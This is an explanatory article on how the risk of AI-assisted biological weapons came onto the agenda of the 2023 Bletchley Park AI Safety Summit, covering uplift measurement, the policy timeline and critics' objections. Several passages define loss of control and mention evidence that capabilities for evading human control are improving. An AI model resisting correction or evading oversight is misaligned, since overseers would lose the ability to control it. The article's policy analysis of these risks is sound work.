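# Biological weapons risk at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

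## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and what is biological misuse of AI?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The UK government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, the wartime home of British Enigma codebreaking. Representatives of 28 governments, including the United States and China, met executives of the leading AI companies, academics and civil society groups. In its scope document, the government identified two dangers. People could use AI to do harm, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, or they could lose control of the systems themselves.

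### Who ran it, and for what

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, chaired the summit. The AI Security Institute's *First AI Safety Summit* lists the Prime Minister's Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the bodies responsible for it. Sunak also brought in two representatives to work with other countries and AI companies before the summit: Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and Matt Clifford, who ran an investment firm. The department itself spent £27.7 million on the event, according to *Response* (2024), its reply to a freedom-of-information request.

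The technical material came largely from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team in the science department that the government had set up earlier in 2023 to study advanced AI. A minister said in September 2023 that its civil servants worked under a senior officer who reported to the department's permanent secretary (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The Taskforce's chair, Hogarth (2024), recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that the summit opened with his team's demonstrations. During the summit, the UK launched the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

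The government wanted a small meeting. In October 2023 Clifford expected about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. He said the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused, UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later put attendance at about 150 representatives over the two days. The second day had its own invitation list, which may account for some of the difference.

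Donelan's department had published five objectives on 4 September. The government wanted participants to share an understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action, and to agree a process for working together internationally. It also wanted them to discuss what individual organisations should do to make their systems safer, and to find areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do. The last objective was to show the good that safe AI could do.

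Day one consisted of eight roundtables, four on kinds of risk and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the roundtable on misuse covered both biosecurity (protection against dangerous biological material) and cybersecurity. The countries present also agreed a joint statement that day, the Bletchley Declaration. On day two the meeting split into two sessions, which Clifford described to MPs a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Sunak chaired one on safety testing with like-minded countries and nine AI companies. Donelan chaired the other, for ministers from all 28 countries, which mainly produced a plan for a shared scientific report.

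### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

"Frontier AI" was the UK government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model at the frontier in 2023 may not be there a year later. At the time of the summit, the term mainly meant large language models, the systems underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that the government published a week before the summit, describes how developers build these models. They first train a model to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, then train it further on smaller, curated sets of text so that it behaves as its developer and users want. The paper also lists the weaknesses of the 2023 models. They regularly produced plausible but wrong answers with high confidence, and they were less reliable on tasks that take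 many steps in sequence, as laboratory work does.

Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. One form is biological misuse, the use of AI to help plan, make or deploy a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system, and it requires no human attacker. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, includes both misuse and loss of control.

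### Chatbots and biological design tools

Discussions of AI and biological weapons involve two different kinds of software, chatbots and biological design tools, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion. A chatbot takes a question in ordinary language and returns text, such as an explanation, advice or a plan. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to help design proteins or other biological material. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), such models can also predict the properties of molecules and evaluate mutations. Researchers use them to develop vaccines and treatments.

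The standard account of the difference comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which circulated a few months before the summit. Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower barriers by putting existing knowledge within reach of more people, while design tools mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm an already skilled group could cause. A world with both might have worse weapons and more people able to make them. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative and did not treat the division as permanent. A design tool whose output worked without laboratory testing would also lower barriers, and a language model with further training on biological data could become a design tool.

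The summit's definition of frontier AI fit chatbots better than biological design tools. The discussion paper excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, because they cannot perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The introduction to the summit did include specific narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

### From intent to attack

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker broadly needs knowledge of what to do, materials and equipment, successful laboratory work, production of enough material, and a means of release. Failure at any one of these stages stops the attack.

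A text-based model can help most with knowledge. A search engine returns documents that the reader must put together, while a language model can combine many sources and explain the result to a beginner. Sandbrink adds that it can point out considerations the user did not know to ask about. He left open whether the models of 2023 actually did this better than a search engine.

A model can help someone plan, but it cannot supply the materials, and suppliers can refuse a customer. Sandbrink therefore put much of his hope in controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical, above all the screening of orders by companies that make DNA. Release is also partly physical, and text can help with planning at most.

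The argument is hardest to settle for laboratory work and production, where the barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink separates three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and a chatbot can do little to supply it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that an experienced person could explain but nobody has bothered to document. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. A model with broad enough knowledge could plausibly supply some of the weak and communal kinds. In the longer run, laboratory robots might reduce the need for somatic knowledge, since a language model can pass instructions to a machine.

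A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that good text leads to a working experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, a methods paper from the UK institute by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, accepts much of this objection. The researchers asked models for a detailed plan to carry out a harmless piece of plant engineering and had other models grade the answers. When human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the automatic graders had passed as feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them. Part of that gap arose because the graders were lenient about one requirement in the marking scheme, so the figure doesn't measure how many plans would have failed in the lab. A more basic problem is that a written task involves no trial and error, and *Long-Form Tasks* says that working out why experiments go wrong is likely to be a major bottleneck.

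### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. The AI Safety Institute (2024) includes this comparison in its definition, with internet search as its example of an existing tool. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers give one group a language model, with or without the internet, and give a control group only the internet. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, sometimes weeks, and the control group's result is the baseline.

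In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 20% complete the task with web search alone and 24% with AI.

- The absolute gain is 24% − 20% = 4 percentage points, or four more successes for every hundred people.
- The relative gain is 4 ÷ 20 = 20%, meaning that the success rate is 1.2 times what it was.

Both figures are correct, but "AI makes success 20% more likely" sounds much more alarming than "four people in a hundred". Neither figure can be calculated from the other alone. If the rates had been 1% and 5%, the absolute gain would still have been 4 points, but AI would have made success five times as likely.

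Without a control group, the researchers would know only that 24% of people with AI completed the task. The model made a very large difference if 4% would have completed it with a search engine, no difference if 24% would have, and lowered the success rate if 30% would have. The last case is possible, since the AI Safety Institute observed in its early work that language models are frequently wrong and may even leave a novice worse off. The Institute also found cases where a model's coaching and troubleshooting might give an advantage over web search, and many where the two gave users broadly the same information. Researchers need a baseline to distinguish these cases and to calculate either the absolute or the relative gain.

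Such tests are still common. In one of its pre-summit studies, on cyber attacks, the institute relied on security experts to judge how well models did at each task, and it acknowledged that it had no baseline of people working without a model. Question-and-answer tests have a similar gap. They measure whether a model answers correctly, but Pencharz and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that the model can help a person do anything. Developers and governments use these tests because they are cheaper and quicker than trials with people.

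Even a proper trial can mislead if it is small. With 100 people in each group, luck alone could easily produce a gap of four people. The 95% confidence interval for the invented result runs from about 7 percentage points worse with AI to about 15 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 24%, the researchers would need close to 1,700 people in each group. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" could therefore miss an effect of this size.

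### Why a small gain could matter, and what the argument needs

Would four points be worth worrying about? For most crimes, perhaps not. The case for concern about biology rests on the size of the possible harm, and it is a multiplication:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from one success

Suppose that the invented trial covered one stage of an attack, and that someone who completes that stage has a 1 in 100 chance of completing all the others. AI then raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.20% to 0.24%. Suppose also that 50 people try over a decade and that a successful attack kills 100,000. The expected toll is 50 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 10,000 deaths without AI and 12,000 with it. An increase of 0.04 percentage points per attempt therefore adds 2,000 expected deaths, though in either case by far the most likely outcome is that no attack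 succeeds.

All the numbers in this example are made up, and it assumes that the four extra people in the AI group are as likely as the rest to pass the next stage. They may be less likely to, because they would have failed the earlier stage without help. If so, a 20% gain at one stage becomes a smaller gain over the whole chain.

The result also depends heavily on how many people try. With 5 attempts instead of 50, the extra toll falls from 2,000 to 200. With no attempts it is zero, however capable the model or deadly the weapon. Sandbrink regarded bioterrorism with specially designed pathogens as improbable, partly because very few people have the motive. But he also noted that more people may attempt a laboratory feat if AI makes it look more achievable. If the number of attempts rises from 50 to 75, the expected toll rises to 75 × 0.0024 × 100,000 = 18,000, which is 8,000 more than without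 AI. Most of that increase comes from the additional attempts, which a trial comparing success rates would not measure.

A trial cannot measure how many people would attempt a biological attack, because its participants are volunteers recruited by researchers. Estimates have to come from past attempts and from police and intelligence work, and both sources are incomplete because people who plan such attacks hide what they are doing.

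## When did biological weapons enter the summit's agenda?

On 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit, the government first used a biological danger as its example of what the meeting was for. A government policy paper in March had briefly mentioned AI and biosecurity, but the June announcement of the summit had not. By 25 September, biological attack was among the first examples given for one of the summit's two main subjects.

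### The March white paper

The UK government's main statement of AI policy in spring 2023 was *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal policy proposal) that Donelan presented to Parliament on 29 March. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields, and she did not intend to legislate at first. The government thought it premature to regulate large language models specifically and proposed to monitor them instead, perhaps by tracking the computing power developers used to train them.

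Biology appears in the white paper mostly as a reason for optimism. The government's examples of what AI could do for the country included predicting the structure of proteins and speeding up the discovery of medicines, and it hoped that AI would help with future pandemics. To illustrate the dangers it described six hypothetical cases:

- deepfake pornography
- an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity
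- unfair credit scoring
- household devices that gather private data
- disinformation
- cyber attacks

The only case under the heading of security was about cyber attacks. The government warned that language models let hackers with little technical skill produce phishing campaigns (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software). Officials later applied much the same reasoning to biology, but in March they used it only for computer crime.

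Biological risk appears later, in a box about dangers that no single regulator covers. The UK government proposed a "central risk function", a team that would identify, rank and monitor AI risks across the whole economy, including those with a high impact but a low probability. It gave two examples of such risks. One was existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning threats to humanity's survival from AI with broad human-level abilities, and the other was "AI biosecurity risks". The government did not explain how AI might create a biological danger, or which kind of AI it had in mind. It also showed little urgency. In the same box, it reminded readers that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk, and it planned to publish a draft register of AI risks only after a year or more.

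The white paper mentions biology in a single phrase, which shows that somebody in government was thinking about AI and biosecurity eight weeks before Sunak met the heads of the leading AI companies. Its two examples, one about biology and the other about very capable systems, also resemble the pair that the government chose six months later for the summit. That may be a coincidence, since both are common examples of an unlikely catastrophe.

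### From the May meeting to the June announcement

On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, who held Donelan's post at the time, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the government regarded as the three most advanced AI laboratories. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes the risks they discussed as ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats. They also discussed voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering.

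Biology does not appear in the statement, though the term "national security" is broad enough to cover biological weapons. The statement is also only a few paragraphs agreed for publication, so the participants may have discussed biological weapons in private without publicising it.

Less than two weeks later, Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the new Taskforce, told the broadcaster TalkTV that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyber attacks, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) of 5 June. He called these near-term risks and distinguished them from the existential danger that a group of experts had just warned about in an open letter. His tone was much more urgent than that of the white paper ten weeks earlier, but the two positions do not strictly conflict, since an attack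 can be possible today and still be unlikely.

The announcement of the summit, which Sunak made only two days after the report appeared, did not include Clifford's warning. In its press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and ways to reduce them through international action. The press release gave no example of a biological risk. It did mention that AI had helped to discover antibiotics against resistant bacteria, and that the experts' letter had compared the danger of AI with that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The comparison concerned how much harm AI might do and did not indicate that AI might help someone cause a pandemic.

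Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty welcomed the summit in the UK government's release, but none of them mentioned biology.

In the same release, the government announced that the foreign secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. It described the subject as the opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security. Biological weapons would fit that description, but the government did not single them out in the announcement.

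### The Biological Security Strategy

On 12 June, five days after Sunak announced the summit, the government published a separate plan for biological threats, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023). It came from the Cabinet Office under Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, not the science department that was preparing the summit. Dowden (2023) told Parliament in *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023* that the aim was to make the country resilient by 2030 to a range of biological threats, including pandemics, biological weapons and accidents. He also wanted the UK to lead the world in responsible innovation.

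The strategy presented AI as a source of protection. BIVDA, the trade association for makers of diagnostic tests, quoted a passage in which the government hoped the life sciences and AI industries would together develop biosecurity products, such as detection systems and new diagnostics.

The link to AI as a danger was less direct. The government cited a 2022 paper on "cyberbiosecurity", the security of the computers, data and automated equipment that modern biology depends on. According to The Stack's *Far from watertight*, a critical article about the strategy, the risks in that paper include the irresponsible application of AI to biology, unauthorised remote access to automated biological manufacturing, and the falling cost of entry to synthetic biology (the engineering of living things for new purposes).

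These concerns differ from the concern that a chatbot could help a beginner plan an attack. Misapplied AI in biological research sounds closer to the biological design tools described earlier, and remote access to a manufacturing system is a computer security problem. A citation is also weak evidence of policy, because officials can use a paper for one point without adopting its whole list of risks. The strategy, like the white paper, therefore connects AI and biological danger only in passing. In June the government had a plan for dealing with biological threats and a plan for an AI summit, but it had not yet presented biological threats as a reason for the summit.

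### September

The government settled the date and place of the summit in late August. In a release of 24 August, which Bletchley Park (2023) republished, it promised talks to build consensus on rapid international action.

Biological risk entered the summit's agenda on 4 September, when the UK government published its first objectives for the event. The government said the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful AI systems create or make much worse, and its only specific example was the spread of access to information that could undermine biosecurity. The objectives did not mention loss of control, or the cyber attacks that Clifford had mentioned together with biological weapons in June.

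The release raised this danger in one sentence, and its five objectives are general and do not mention biology. The government also used medicine to illustrate the benefits of AI, citing lifesaving technology and faster drug discovery. Still, officials could have chosen any danger to explain the purpose of an international summit, and they chose this one. Clifford had spoken of recipes for weapons, while the release referred more narrowly to information, the part of an attack where a text-based model can help most.

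Pickering (2023) repeated the example in nearly the same words on a website for new businesses on 5 September. Her article shows how the government's message spread, but it is not independent evidence of what officials were planning.

The government used the example again on 19 September in a written ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), where it was still the only danger given to explain the summit's focus. This repetition makes it unlikely that a press officer chose the example arbitrarily the first time. The statement also confirmed that the science department had set up the central risk function proposed in March, which was meant to monitor AI biosecurity risks. By then, the government was already using those risks to make the public case for the summit.

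Three days later, Dowden told the UN General Assembly that the summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines", as reported in LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). Ministers had now spoken publicly, on separate occasions, about both dangers the summit would focus on.

On 25 September, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in the Guardian article *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* that concern about criminals or terrorists using AI to cause mass destruction would dominate the summit. British officials were travelling abroad to seek support for a joint statement about rogue actors who might use AI to kill on a large scale. Some people around Sunak feared that AI would soon be powerful enough to help individuals make biological weapons. This was a prediction about future models, whereas Clifford's claim in June was about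 existing ones. Stacey and Milmo linked the officials' growing concern to recent discussions with technology executives.

The government published its introduction to the summit the same day. It confirmed much of the story, but the agenda was broader than the Guardian's headline suggested. The government listed biological attacks as one example of misuse, along with cyber attacks, interference with critical systems and the development of dangerous technologies, and the agenda also covered loss of control. The department updated the introduction on 31 October, so some of the present wording may date from after the Guardian's report.

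### Did the emphasis follow the companies and the Taskforce?

The table sets the government's contacts with AI companies and the development of the Taskforce beside its public references to biology.

| Date in 2023 | Companies and the Taskforce | Biology as a risk of AI |
|---|---|---|
| March | The government has already announced the Taskforce | Mentioned once, as a low-probability risk |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | Absent from the joint statement |
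| 7 June | Company heads welcome the summit | Absent from the announcement |
| 12 June | | Mentioned in a paper cited in the Biological Security Strategy |
| 4–7 September | Formal talks with companies begin and the Taskforce gets a new name | The only danger given as an example |
| 25 September | The Guardian reports recent talks with executives | Prominent, with cyber attacks and loss of control |

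The emphasis came after the UK government created the Taskforce, which did not begin as a team for studying catastrophic risks. In the March white paper, the government expected it to build British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath chatbots, and to help the country benefit from them. After the May meeting, the government added that the Taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety. Hogarth was appointed chair in June. The government did not change the name from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce until 7 September. According to the statement in the UK Parliament record, the new name recognised the Taskforce's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security.

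That was three days after the government first used biosecurity to explain the summit. The timing suggests that ministers were changing how they described the Taskforce and the summit together. Some of the same people worked on both, and the Taskforce's new advisory board included three senior national security officials. The dates cannot show whether the Taskforce persuaded ministers to emphasise biology or ministers gave the Taskforce a job they had already decided on.

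The companies' role is harder to date, because the government was in contact with them for months. Sunak met the three chief executives almost 15 weeks before biology became the summit's leading example, so they had plenty of time to influence the choice. Black and Clifford began the formal pre-summit discussions in the week of 4 September, as the government published the example, so those discussions are very unlikely to explain it. The discussions could have contributed to the stronger emphasis three weeks later, which would fit the connection that Stacey and Milmo drew.

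The white paper shows that officials had listed the risk before Sunak met the chief executives in May, although they then considered it improbable and had no particular plan for it. It is the best evidence that the companies did not introduce the subject at that meeting. It does not rule out an earlier influence, since more than 130 organisations and individuals, including businesses, had commented on the government's AI proposals in 2022.

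The important change therefore came between 7 June and 4 September, when biology went from being absent to being the summit's only example of a danger. On 4 September the UK government said it had based its objectives on early consultation and evidence it had gathered. It did not identify the evidence, and the only consultation it described was a roundtable with civil society groups the week before.

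## Why was biological misuse paired with loss of control?

The UK government paired loss of control with misuse in general, and a biological attack was one example of misuse. According to the summit's scope document, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government chose these two dangers because it thought that both were most likely to come from the most capable AI systems and that other international bodies already dealt with most of the remaining harms.

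### The wording of the scope document

The government wrote that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier of AI, and it picked out two categories. The first was misuse, where new AI capabilities help a "bad actor", and the first examples given were biological and cyber attacks. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to follow human values and intentions, though the government gave no example of how that might happen.

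Both categories have the same wording in an earlier copy and in the final version of 31 October, so the pairing was not added at the last minute.

Biology is a small part of the text. It appears in the same phrase as cyber attacks, and the government did not rank one above the other. The government also wanted countries to combat misuse by "non-state actors" (individuals and groups such as terrorists), which was a different problem from secret weapons programmes run by governments.

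Misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of jobs fell outside the summit's main focus. The UK government thought existing international processes and national policies were best suited to address them. It named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy) and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. For Britain, it pointed to the work announced in the March white paper. It said it did not mean to minimise these risks.

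The government could have chosen different categories of risk. Three days before it published the scope document, Dowden told the UN that the main dangers would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment", UN News (2023) reported. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, so it corresponds roughly to loss of control. Misadventure, or accident, has no category of its own in the document.

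Dowden's examples also included deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose. If intent were the only test, deepfakes and much other false information would count as misuse, but the government put misinformation among the wider societal risks. It evidently also considered how severe a harm might be and which systems could cause it.

### How biology became the headline

Journalists needed a concrete danger, and the government's only concrete examples were of misuse, with biology first. The Guardian's print headline on 25 September mentioned only bioweapons. Another article, *AI summit to focus on fears it will be used by terrorists*, mentioned only "bio attacks" in its headline, although its text also mentioned cyber attacks and systems that escape human control.

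Officials encouraged this emphasis. Biosecurity had been their only example on 4 September. In October they circulated a draft joint statement for the summit, and Britain wanted countries to express particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, The Herald reported. He then listed terrorism, cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ended with loss of control, which he called the "most unlikely but extreme" case.

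By then some of the press had reduced the agenda to two frightening scenarios. Gizmodo's *This AI Threat Summit Is a Doomer’s Paradise* described the meeting as being about runaway AI and computer-generated bioweapons. It left out cyber attacks, which the government had listed alongside biological ones, probably because readers were more familiar with hacking than with the new idea of a weapon made with a chatbot's help.

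### Testing the case for the two dangers

The government never presented its case as a formal argument. Its scope document and its release of 4 September nevertheless contain four premises:

1. The danger is most likely to come from frontier AI.
2. The harm could be very large.
3. The harm could cross national borders.
4. No other international body is dealing with the danger adequately.

If all four hold, a new international meeting should concentrate on that danger. The draft statement that Milligan and Deutsch saw also attributed both misuse and problems of control partly to the fact that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

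Loss of control fits the first premise almost by definition, because a system has to be very capable before people could struggle to correct or stop it. A model that only predicts protein structures is unlikely to pose this risk. Biological misuse fits less well, because biological design tools, which are narrow systems, can also contribute to it. The government allowed for this by including specific narrow systems "in a small number of cases". It wrote that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general systems that use narrow ones as tools.

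The United States had the same worry. In an executive order issued days before the summit, the Biden administration required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for any other kind, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A lower threshold makes sense only if smaller, specialised models could also be dangerous.

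The two kinds of software have since moved closer together. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects people to ask AI agents biological questions, and the agents to run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes him, adds that most biological design tools are open source and lack guardrails. A summit focused on frontier companies could therefore cover the agents but not the tools they use.

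The frontier also moves. If only the best model can help with a dangerous biological task this year, cheaper models will probably be able to in a few years, so biological misuse may not remain a frontier risk. Even supporters of the summit's scope disagreed about where the frontier was. *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023) argued that the public version of GPT-4 was not a frontier model, and that only an early version kept inside OpenAI was. By contrast, the UK government's summary of the misuse roundtable treats "GPT4 and equivalents" as the latest frontier systems.

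Both dangers satisfy the second premise, since a pandemic could kill millions and some experts think loss of control could threaten humanity's survival. But the premise concerns only the size of the harm, and the two dangers differ considerably in likelihood. People had made and used biological weapons before, so the open question in 2023 was how much AI would add to the risk. Nobody had lost control of an AI system in the sense the government meant. According to the House of Lords Library, experts still disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk, and the damage would depend on the system's powers and objectives. The Library also cites a December 2025 finding by the AI Security Institute that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving.

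The third premise is the easiest to satisfy. A contagious disease spreads between countries, and an attacker in one country can use a model built in another. An agent that does not pass from person to person would do most of its damage in one place, but the model would still have crossed a border. An uncontrolled system connected to the internet could also affect people far from its developer. But misinformation also crosses borders easily, and so does bias in a model used worldwide. The premise is therefore a good reason to hold an international meeting, but it does not help to choose which dangers to discuss there.

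The fourth reason is stronger for loss of control than for biology. No treaty covered loss of control, though other governments had begun to think about it. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted any agreement at the summit to match the EU's planned AI law, including its attention to cyber misuse and loss of control. The Biological Weapons Convention already banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. But it dates from the 1970s and was written to restrain governments, whereas the summit was about what individuals might do with a chatbot. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* points out that the convention also lacks a formal way to check that members comply. An AI summit could reasonably take up part of what the treaty left open.

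Existing bodies also had gaps in membership. CSIS counted nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Their absence supports the government's claim that a new meeting was needed. But it also weakens the government's reason for leaving out bias and misinformation, since most of the bodies it named for those subjects did not include China either.

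The four premises are reasonable grounds for discussing both dangers, but they do not justify excluding everything that the government excluded. Politics may partly explain the government's choice.

### Was biology chosen because agreement was easy?

One explanation is that governments could readily agree about biological weapons. In the CSIS commentary, Frank expected consensus on biological safety measures to be "reasonably easy to reach". He noted that every country represented at Bletchley was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention.

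Of the 28 governments at the summit, counting the United Kingdom, all but Israel are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. The UK government's list of attendees includes Israel, and *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), places it among the countries that have neither signed nor joined the treaty.

The mistake only slightly weakens Frank's argument, because almost every government in the room had formally renounced these weapons, and Israel joined the others in agreeing the Bletchley Declaration. A bigger weakness is that countries can agree to ban a weapon and still disagree about how to enforce the ban. The treaty, for example, has no verification system. Governments could likewise agree that terrorists should not use AI to make weapons but disagree about who should test the models and who should see the results.

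Frank's comparison with cyber attacks is more persuasive. American officials worried about hacking and industrial espionage by the Chinese state, and Britain had invited China to the summit. Discussion of cyber attacks there seemed to be limited to those by individuals and groups, which Frank thought helped to avoid an argument between rivals. Biological attacks by terrorists were easier to discuss because the American and Chinese governments could both see their countries as possible victims.

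Frank was explaining why agreement should be possible. He did not claim that Britain had picked biology for that reason, and the government never said so. The motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Officials may also have found it convenient to treat the two risks together because the policies they wanted would serve both. In the draft statement, they called for ways to measure dangerous capabilities, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside governments. A single programme could test a model for both its knowledge of biology and its ability to escape supervision, even though a terrorist attack and an AI system that resists correction have quite different causes.

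### The objection that present harms lost out

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Its coordinators were the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British trade unions), the data campaign Connected by Data and the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main American trade union federation (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

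The signatories thought the summit was too concerned with remote "existential risks" when AI was already harming people. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, people wrongly judged to be bad borrowers, and police forces that relied on discredited methods of predicting crime. They also objected to the guest list, because the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had little say.

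The full text, which the TUC published, does not mention biological weapons or terrorism. The word "existential" fits loss of control much better than it fits an attack by a small group. Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) similarly warned against "speculative discourses" about existential threats. According to a passage quoted by AIPressRoom, the government's own discussion paper recorded the same complaint about loss of control, which many experts thought very unlikely and some thought distracted attention from present harms. Critics of the summit therefore left the case for discussing biology largely unanswered, and did not say whether they also considered an AI-assisted biological attack speculative.

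The evidence partly supports them on the guest list. The government's list of attendees included the AI Now Institute, Mozilla's foundation and other groups that work on discrimination, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions. CSIS noted that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met separately at the British Library.

The UK government replied that it had divided the work and had not abandoned the other subjects. It and its partners had planned 24 events before the summit, and participants at these events raised bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. The government reported that participants broadly agreed with the risks the summit was addressing and added others. This is weak evidence of support, because officials wrote the summary and did not try to establish whether participants shared a single view. The government also promised that the new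 AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation, as well as cyber and biological dangers.

The summit still covered some of the excluded subjects. One of the four roundtables on risk, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society. The UK government's programme listed its topics as election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The participants concluded that the societal risks of known frontier systems were an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, to test models for their social effects, and to give ordinary citizens more say.

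Their conclusion challenges the first premise in the government's case. If frontier models themselves endanger democracy and equality, the government cannot exclude those harms on the ground that they arise elsewhere. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, challenged the second premise in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. According to CSIS, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that takes away an elderly man's healthcare is not existential for him. Harms to individuals can also be very large in total when they affect many people.

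Caetano and Simpson-Young, of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, defended the summit's narrow scope. They thought it should cover only risks that are largely specific to frontier AI and that threaten public safety, because existing work on AI standards did not deal with those risks and moved too slowly. They also compared AI with nuclear power, where the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima set back the whole industry, and argued that preventing a catastrophe protects the benefits of AI for everyone. But they overstated the evidence when they wrote that existing models were "proven" capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic. The studies available in 2023 had no control group, so they could not establish this.

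Whether present harms lost out depends on how they were handled elsewhere. The British government was relying on the white paper, under which it did not at first intend to pass new laws, so critics had reason to doubt that it would deal with these harms adequately. Prospects were better in the EU, where Amnesty and other groups were already campaigning for stronger human rights protections in the AI law, which could do more than a two-day meeting.

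### The objection from developers of open models

Some AI developers feared instead that governments would use the risk of bioterrorism to justify restrictions on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model so that anyone can download, study and change it. Meta had done this with Llama 2, and the French company Mistral was building its business on such models.

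Biological misuse is harder to guard against when models are openly released, because the release is permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but a developer can do neither with copies that people have already downloaded. Participants in the roundtable on unpredictable advances raised this concern about misuse and also asked for an open discussion of the benefits. It seemed to CSIS that the scepticism about open release was aimed almost entirely at Llama 2.

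The best-known reply was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed. The signatories included Schaake, Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and staff of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. In their view, public access lets independent researchers find faults, helps regulators monitor powerful systems, and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

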